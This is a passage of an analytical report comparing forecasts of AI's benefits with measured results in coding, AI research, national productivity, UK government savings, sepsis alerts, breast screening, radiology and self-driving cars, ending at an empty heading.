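Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold increase meant for research. Kwa's simplest model treats research output as the product of coding and everything else, with equal weight on each:

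research output = (amount of code)^½ × (amount of other work)^½

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. Kwa concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but noted that colleagues at METR disagreed.

The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but they didn't finish any sooner. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same work, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is barely useful, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the gain in research output to about 1.6-fold, which would still be large.

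Code also has to be usable. In early tests alongside METR's first trial, AI agents working alone often got the main function of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the project required. Models have improved enormously since then, but the problem remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A model that falls short can still save a great deal of time if somebody else finishes the job, but a forecast that counts every attempted task as completed will be too high.

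### Is AI speeding up the AI labs?

AI companies are among the heaviest users of these tools, so a large effect should be visible in how quickly they improve their own models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking for such an effect at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

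The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

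Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself that October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of that work while people remain involved. The two findings are compatible because faster coding doesn't shorten the rest of a project, such as the half of the week that the engineer still spends on design, meetings and reviews. METR and Google may also have measured progress in different ways, so their results don't establish that AI helps Anthropic more than it helps Google.

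## Productivity forecasts for whole economies and governments

Economists who forecast AI's effect on a whole economy usually start with the time it saves on single tasks, which is what the coding trials measured, and scale that up. Their forecasts in 2023 and 2024 ranged from under 1 percent of output to about a quarter. In January 2025 the British government used a similar method and announced possible gains of £45 billion a year.

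### Four numbers multiplied

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu set out the arithmetic in a 2024 working paper, which a journal published the next year as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He relied on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. When some tasks become cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the saving. If tasks that make up 10 percent of costs become 20 percent cheaper, the economy gets about 2 percent more from the same workers and machines. Acemoglu's version has four inputs:

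gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost per task × labour's share of cost

1. AI could speed up 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their value. This comes from a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.
2. Using AI would pay within ten years for 23 percent of those tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. Acemoglu took this share from an MIT study of computer vision.
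3. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent, the average of two experiments. One found a gain of 14 percent among customer support agents, and the other found 40 percent on writing tasks.
4. Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of the tasks, and the rest (equipment, buildings) gets no cheaper.

Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's working paper gave an upper limit of 0.66 percent. He then lowered it to about 0.5 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. National output would rise by more than productivity because firms would also invest, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range for the output gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

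The second input, 23 percent, is the easiest to dispute. It is probably too low for language models, because a chatbot subscription costs little and works in any office, while a computer vision system often has to be built for one factory or shop. The 27 percent figure reflects tools that are now several years old.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula with different inputs. It retains the 19.9 and 57 percent, drops the test of whether automation pays, and replaces the 27 percent with 175 percent, a projection from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The product is about 20 percent. But 175 percent is a rise in output per hour, whereas Acemoglu's input is a fall in cost, which can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who does 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64 percent less time on each task, and with 64 percent the formula gives 7.2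 percent. (Hulten's theorem is only approximate for changes this large. The gain would be higher if the economy shifted towards the tasks that had become cheap.)

| | Exposed | Worth automating | Saving per task | Labour's share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Same, if automation always pays | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 57% | 3.1% |
| Same, with a larger saving | 19.9% | 100% | 62% | 57% | 7.0% |
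| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 57% | 19.9% |

### Goldman Sachs's 7 percent and McKinsey's trillions

The third row shows what it would take to reach Goldman Sachs's forecast, which MIT Sloan summarises as $7 trillion, or 7 percent of world output, over ten years. Goldman's economists used a different model. In 2023 they estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of work in the United States and 18 percent worldwide, and assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs. They didn't apply Acemoglu's test of whether automation would pay. They forecast about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for the United States, about twenty times his figure. The ten years begin only once adoption is widespread, so the forecast is conditional and has no calendar date.

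The consultancy McKinsey's estimate of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year is larger still, but most of it comes from older kinds of AI and analytics ($11.0 to $17.7 trillion) rather than generative AI ($6.1 to $7.9 trillion). McKinsey listed uses of AI across industries and added up what each might be worth if companies adopted it. The total is potential value, and McKinsey's forecast of actual growth was much more modest. It expected generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040, depending on how fast companies adopted it. The bottom of that range is close to Acemoglu's forecast.

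### Danish pay records

None of these forecasts is due yet, but some early results are available. The most careful come from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to monthly records of pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their latest survey reached 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. It covered 11 occupations, including software development, journalism and customer support, in which the researchers expected early effects.

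By December 2024, chatbots had had no measurable effect on users' earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. The same was true for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Employers that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at the same rates as other employers. Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, as it had in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

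Many of these workers nevertheless believed they were saving time. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained people to use them, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Across all workplaces, 85 percent of users said they used the time they saved for other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to noticeably affect the average.

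Productivity may have risen even though pay stayed flat. If employees produce more for the same salary, their employer or its customers gain, and the gain doesn't appear in pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts later than 2022, so they couldn't measure output. The pay records also end before the far more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

Managers can judge output better, but their answers are also impressions. Early in 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, several times Acemoglu's rate and about a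 third of Goldman's for the United States.

### A good year for American productivity

US productivity growth has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that it had reached about 2.7 percent in 2025, roughly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the benefits of AI were becoming visible. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 while output still looked strong, which implied more output per hour worked. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote at about the same time that AI was not visible in the data on employment, productivity or inflation.

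One year of data can't show which forecast is right, because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next. The 0.07-point gain Acemoglu forecast would be undetectable, and Goldman's 1.5 points would be detectable only after several years. Productivity growth in 2025 also has other possible explanations. Firms may have stopped hiring and asked more of existing staff, and spending on data centres adds to national output whether or not it makes anyone work faster. Better evidence would be a rise concentrated in the industries that use AI most, starting after they adopted it. Software companies' productivity was growing quickly long before chatbots, so high growth there would be weak evidence on its own.

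### Reorganising first

Brynjolfsson and other economists explain weak early results with what they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a week. The firm puts 10 of them to work on training and new procedures, and output falls to 90. Official statistics count those 10 people's hours but not the know-how they create, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Later the 10 return to ordinary work, the new procedures make everyone 15 percent faster, and output rises to 115.

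The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark may be at the low point before a similar rise, because employers there have invested in training and oversight with no visible return so far.

Disappointing results seem to confirm the argument, but they are equally what one would expect if AI had little to offer. Testing the argument requires a date and a comparison group. If it is right, firms that adopted AI early and have finished reorganising should produce more per hour than similar firms that haven't, and the gap should widen for some years. If firms that reorganised in 2024 are no further ahead by about 2029, delay will no longer be a good explanation. The argument would also fail if firms turned out to have spent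 little on training and new procedures, since there would then be no hidden investment to pay off. Two years of Danish pay records can't refute it, because the period is too short and the records measure pay rather than output per hour.

### Britain's £45 billion

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) put the "savings and productivity benefits" of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 percent of public spending. The consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, according to The Stack. By March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was speaking of "£45 billion savings in efficiency", as Pinsent Masons reported, which sounds much more like available cash than the review's wording does.

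Ministers explained the figure when Parliament pressed them. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a letter that divides it into three parts:

- £36 billion from simplifying and automating work
- £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels
- £6 billion from less fraud and error

The £36 billion was the low end of a range that went up to £72 billion. Adding the other two parts gives a range of £46 billion to £82 billion, which probably explains the "4 to 7 percent". Officials had analysed central government, the health service and the police, and scaled the results up to the whole public sector. The department's written answer *Electronic Government* (2025) mentions only the civil service as the starting point. The letter gave no date beyond "the long term".

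The £36 billion depends on estimates of how much public sector work is routine, some of which the news site POLITICO obtained through freedom of information requests. According to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, officials classed as routine 62 percent of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, 48 percent of executive officers' work and none of senior civil servants'. They assumed that AI could automate all of the routine work and a tenth of the rest, as Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) reported. On those assumptions, AI could automate about 66 percent of an administrative assistant's job and 53 percent of an executive officer's.

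In a methodology note that Verdict quotes, the department acknowledged that it had not assessed whether existing AI could do these tasks. Acemoglu assumed that automation would be worthwhile for 23 percent of exposed tasks. Applying his share to the £36 billion would reduce it to about £8 billion. His share now looks too low, given how much AI has improved since 2024, but the department had no evidence for a share close to 100 percent.

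Laura Gilbert, a former head of AI in the government, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" and the result "a guess". She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved. The Treasury left the figure out of its June 2025 spending plans. Darren Jones (2025), a Treasury minister, explained in *Public Sector* that it was a long-term estimate, and that departments would instead have to find savings of at least 5 percent by 2028–29. A department could meet that target by cutting services without automating anything. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed hype, including the £45 billion claim, as one of four barriers to digital government.

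An earlier British forecast, the Government Digital Service's *The Digital Efficiency Report* (2012), predicted savings of £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year if government services became digital by default. The 2025 review found that 47 percent of central government services still had no digital route, although some of those may have few users.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The government also had evidence from a trial. From October to December 2024, it gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that the officials saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

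The 26-minute figure comes from a survey question that asked users to pick a range, from less than 5 minutes a day to more than an hour. Analysts took the middle of each range and averaged the answers. Only 7,115 people responded, and they were keener users than the rest. Just 2 percent of them had never used Copilot, while about 20 percent of all licence holders didn't use it in a typical month. If those inactive users saved nothing, the average per licence falls to about 21 minutes. Nobody timed the work to check these estimates, and the programmers in METR's trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

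The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations in the trial, examined its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 300 staff kept a diary for a week and recorded some 1,400 tasks, noting how long each took and guessing how long it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluation counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot, a correction that few studies attempt.

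| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Counting every extra task as a complete loss is harsh, since some were presumably useful. Even so, multiplying the corrected savings by the number of tasks of each kind gives about 25 minutes per person per working day, almost the same as the government-wide figure. Both figures are based on people's own estimates. The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without it do set tasks. The Copilot users summarised reports better and in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for their colleagues, but they took longer over a spreadsheet analysis and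 made more mistakes.

The two evaluations therefore broadly agree about how much time users thought they saved. The department also looked for signs that the saved time had raised productivity, and found none. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. But the department interviewed only six of those colleagues and didn't measure any team's output, so it could easily have missed a gain. Some users said they used the time for more valuable work, while others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk.

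Verdict roughly valued the time saved in the trial at £50 million a year. Across the whole civil service, that would be £1.25 billion to £1.5 billion, against about £140 million for the licences. This is a good return if the time savings are real, but it is only about 3 percent of £45 billion. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, told Verdict that saved time becomes a financial saving only when staff lose their jobs. This is slightly too strict, because a department can also take on more work without hiring. Showing that it had done so would require a record of how much work it completed before and after, which neither evaluation collected.

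## Medical AI: predicted lives saved and trial results

The boldest claims in forecasts for medical AI are about saving lives. MedTech Europe (2020), the trade body for medical device makers, announced that AI could save 400,000 lives, €200 billion and 1.8 billion hours of health workers' time a year in Europe. The lives saved would equal roughly one in twelve of all deaths in the European Union. Researchers have since tested a few such applications on real patients, with very mixed results.

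### How 400,000 lives added up

The estimate comes from *The socio-economic impact of AI in healthcare* (Biundo, Pease and colleagues, 2020), a report by the consultancy Deloitte. MedTech Europe commissioned it, with financial support from Intel, Johnson & Johnson, Medtronic and ResMed. The report took published figures for how much an AI application reduces deaths from a condition and multiplied each by the number of people in the EU who die of that condition every year. It left out uptake, in effect assuming that everyone who could benefit already has the technology.

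In an appendix, Biundo and colleagues calculated that robots could save €7.8 billion a year in nurses' salaries in Europe. They multiplied the salaries of all 3 million nurses by the share of their time spent on work away from patients (25 percent) and the share of that work robots could do (30 percent). The calculation assumes that every nurse gets a robot's help and that the robots cost nothing.

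| Type of AI | Lives saved per year, at most | Parts that the report itemises |
|---|---|---|
| Wearables, such as smart watches | 313,000 | Predicting falls: 1,800 |
| Monitoring of patients | 42,000 | Predicting seizures, heart failure and similar events: 22,000. Checking that patients take their medicine: 20,000 |
| Medical imaging | 41,000 | Breast cancer: 16,000. Better scans with less radiation: 11,600. Chest X-rays: 1,900 |
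| Personal health apps | 7,000 | Diet and behaviour: 7,000 |
| Total | 403,000 | |

Wearables supply more than three quarters of the total, yet the report explains less than 1 percent of their share. Heart disease probably accounts for most of the 311,000 lives left unexplained, because few other conditions kill enough people for wearables to save that many. But where the report discusses wearables for the heart, the only benefits it mentions are fewer hospital stays and savings of up to €36.9 billion. Its sources for wearables include product pages from Medtronic and Boston Scientific, and Johnson & Johnson's announcement of a study to find out whether a phone app and an Apple Watch could reduce the risk of stroke.

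Nobody appears to have measured wearables reducing deaths on a scale close to this. The forecast hasn't strictly failed, since it has no date and depends on universal use. Biundo and colleagues warned that their figures described the size of the potential, not the net benefit. Without wearables, that potential would be about 90,000 lives.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4 percent rise in mortality. Software that spots sepsis early could therefore save lives, but how many also depends on whether staff act on its alerts and how much sooner treatment starts. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 sepsis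 patients die. If an alarm catches 600 of the 1,000, staff act on half of those alerts, and those 300 patients get treatment two hours sooner, the alarm prevents three or four deaths, assuming the delay itself causes the 4 percent rise.

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

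Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18 percent of all patients but missed 1,709 (67 percent) of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis, and most of those had already received timely antibiotics. The other 183 had not, which is about one for every 38 patients flagged.

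Singh and Epic had defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and Singh didn't accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to recognise sepsis that doctors have already noticed.

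Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
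| Only those before that point and before staff ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of cases, staff had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect how little anyone knows about a patient early on. Still, an AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, and this was when a warning would have been most useful. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported similarly poor results in two Texas emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7 percent of cases and gave a median warning of zero minutes.

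According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic told *Wired* that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. Epic also objected that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have made the model miss even more cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's other evidence was a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis. A mediocre alarm could reduce deaths by making staff more alert, but other improvements in care could also explain the reduction.

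#### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time, testing supported the company's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 patient visits, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new model was still useful when they counted only scores from before clinicians reacted. In the cases it caught, it was ahead of the staff by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

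At a setting that catches 60 percent of cases, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and at Michigan these made up 30 percent of all cases. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so a hospital that skips this step might get worse results.

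By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether version 2 reduces deaths.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts got an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with help from nurses and intensive care doctors. It caught 82 percent of sepsis cases. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at five hospitals entered an assessment for 89 percent of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they assessed. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of alerts from Epic's model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

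Some of TREWS's advantage comes from alerting later. At clinicians' request, one hospital's version held back alerts until there was a sign of organ trouble, which makes an alert more likely to be right. The percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because clinicians judged whether a TREWS alert was correct, while Singh's team applied a fixed definition to patients' records.

Two studies of TREWS appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. In one, Roy Adams and colleagues examined 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients' risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did so in that time, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent. In the other, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed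 the alert promptly. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier version of the second study. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded a company that sells the system.

Scientific American wrote that the results suggested TREWS had reduced mortality. The study design can't establish that, because TREWS monitored every patient and the researchers compared those whose alerts were answered promptly with those whose alerts weren't. For example, two wards might each have 500 sepsis patients and an alarm that has no effect on survival. On the well-staffed ward, 14 percent die and nurses answer 80 percent of alerts promptly. On the overstretched ward, 18 percent die and nurses answer 20 percent promptly. Across both wards, 14.8 percent of patients with a prompt answer die, compared with 17.2 percent of the rest, so the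 useless alarm seems to cut deaths by 14 percent.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, which removes some of this bias but probably not all of it. Obvious sepsis is easier to confirm and treat than sepsis with confusing symptoms. The bias could instead understate the benefit if staff responded fastest to the patients most likely to die. Unlike the study of blood drones in Rwanda, the TREWS studies had no comparison group of hospitals still waiting for the system. Even if prompt confirmation caused the whole difference in mortality, confirming every alert promptly instead of none would have saved about 230 of the 6,877 patients.

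*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of hospital sepsis alerts in Thailand. In the alert group, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 percent under ordinary care, a modest change in treatment. The same review found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts had measured patient outcomes as well as diagnostic accuracy.

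The best evidence that an alarm can save lives comes from a different system, which detects any kind of deterioration by analysing how often nurses check a patient and what they write down. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reported a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue as usual. Over about 60,000 hospital stays, patients' risk of death at any given time was 36 percent lower in the units with the alarm. An effect that large needs replication, but the trial is much stronger evidence than a comparison between fast and slow responders.

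### Breast screening in Sweden

The forecast for breast screening was more modest and much better tested. Even a good programme misses some tumours that cause symptoms before the next appointment. These interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. In 83 cases the software gave the image its highest risk score and marked the right place, and radiologists looking back could see at least a faint sign of the tumour. The researchers concluded that AI could prevent up to 19 percent of interval cancers. One of them worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software.

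Kristina Lång led the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, ScreenPoint's software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

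| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. An earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Radiologists' hours probably fell by less than 44 percent, because they also have to discuss doubtful cases and examine the women they call back.

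In the final results, published in 2026, interval cancers were 12 percent lower with AI. Because there were only 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other, the uncertainty range runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. That range includes both the earlier estimate of a 19 percent reduction and no effect. The trial's formal aim was to rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 percent or more, and it did. The share of cancers caught at screening rose by a statistically significant amount.

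MASAI hasn't shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. Showing that would take many more years of follow-up and probably more women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more of them could lead to more treatment without preventing any deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

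The MASAI trial allows a rough check of one part of the Deloitte forecast. Biundo and colleagues expected AI to save up to 16,000 of the 85,000 people in the EU who die of breast cancer each year. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening. If one in ten of these extra detections saved a life, saving 16,000 people would take about 114 million screenings a year, nearly twice the number of women in the EU aged 50 to 69. Countries with too few radiologists might gain more than Sweden, but the forecast still looks several times too high.

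It also relied partly on the report's claim that AI could interpret mammogram results 30 times faster than doctors, with 99 percent accuracy. That claim appears to come from a misunderstanding of a study on the report's source list, in which the software extracted information from written reports and did not analyze X-rays.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers about 460,000 women in Germany, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI for each examination. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that the gain seen in the trial also occurs in ordinary clinics.

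Newer software may not prevent more interval cancers. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a later version of MASAI's software gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 percent.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

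At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training.

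Hinton's prediction was partly right for one narrow task. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, many of them at Google, reported in *Nature* that their AI had outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. That test used stored images, and by 2021 no AI could outperform radiologists across the full range of scans. Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together. MASAI's results fit that revised forecast well, since one radiologist with AI generally did better than two without it.

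In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said his original prediction was that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" after about five years. That version is about uptake, and it clearly failed. His outer limit of ten years has also passed. The Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. These figures show that hospitals still want radiologists, but they don't measure how accurately the AI of late 2026 reads a scan.

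Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, helped develop an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Faster reading need not reduce the number of jobs if doctors order more scans. According to a chart in Biundo and colleagues' report, the number of radiologists in the EU rose by 62 percent between 2000 and 2020, while the number of CT, MRI and PET images rose by 792 percent. Each radiologist therefore had about five and a half times as many images to deal with in 2020 as in 2000.

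The advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than the prediction behind it. Radiologists need at least five years of training after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have begun to reduce the number of new radiologists in about 2021, and restarting would have taken another five years to help. Hospitals and universities ignored the advice, but it may have influenced some students. A doctor writing in The New Republic knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

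## How benefit forecasts enter approvals and safety cases

Regulators usually have to decide whether to approve a self-driving car before anyone can measure how many lives it saves, so they rely on forecasts instead of results. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, who then ran NHTSA, noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die if the country waited for perfect cars. RAND, an American research institute, published an answer the next year, and Waymo still cites it.

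### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared letting the public use self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, how much extra travel they cause, and how much safer ordinary cars become. Early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under every combination of assumptions they explored, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

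RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they reach 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

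The claim that waiting could lead to over half a million more deaths comes from the difference of 520,000. Kalra and Groves reasoned that the software improves with the miles it drives, so a large fleet would improve faster than a few test cars. Cars also take decades to spread, so a late start leaves less time to save lives.

In a rough calculation, nearly all of the gap in lives saved between early release and waiting comes from the assumption that a strict rule delays the cars by 20 years. The calculation assumes that uptake rises in a straight line to 80 percent, that the early cars' safety gain rises in a straight line from 10 to 90 percent by 2035, and that about 52,000 people a year would otherwise die (a plausible average if travel keeps growing). Multiplying those deaths by uptake and the cut in risk for each year to 2070 gives about 1.1 million lives saved with early release and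 560,000 with waiting, very close to RAND's totals. If the early cars had been 90 percent safer from the first day, they would have saved only about 31,000 more.

By the same rough calculation, waiting for safer cars can save more lives if the delay is short enough. RAND assumed that the safer cars would take 30 years to reach 80 percent of miles driven, and the early ones 40. On that assumption, waiting saves more lives if the delay is shorter than about six years. If the safer cars spread no faster than the early ones, the delay must be less than one year. Kalra and Groves, however, found no scenario in which waiting saved more lives in the long run, and they thought it implausible that the cars would improve rapidly without wide use.

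### A small service with a large gain

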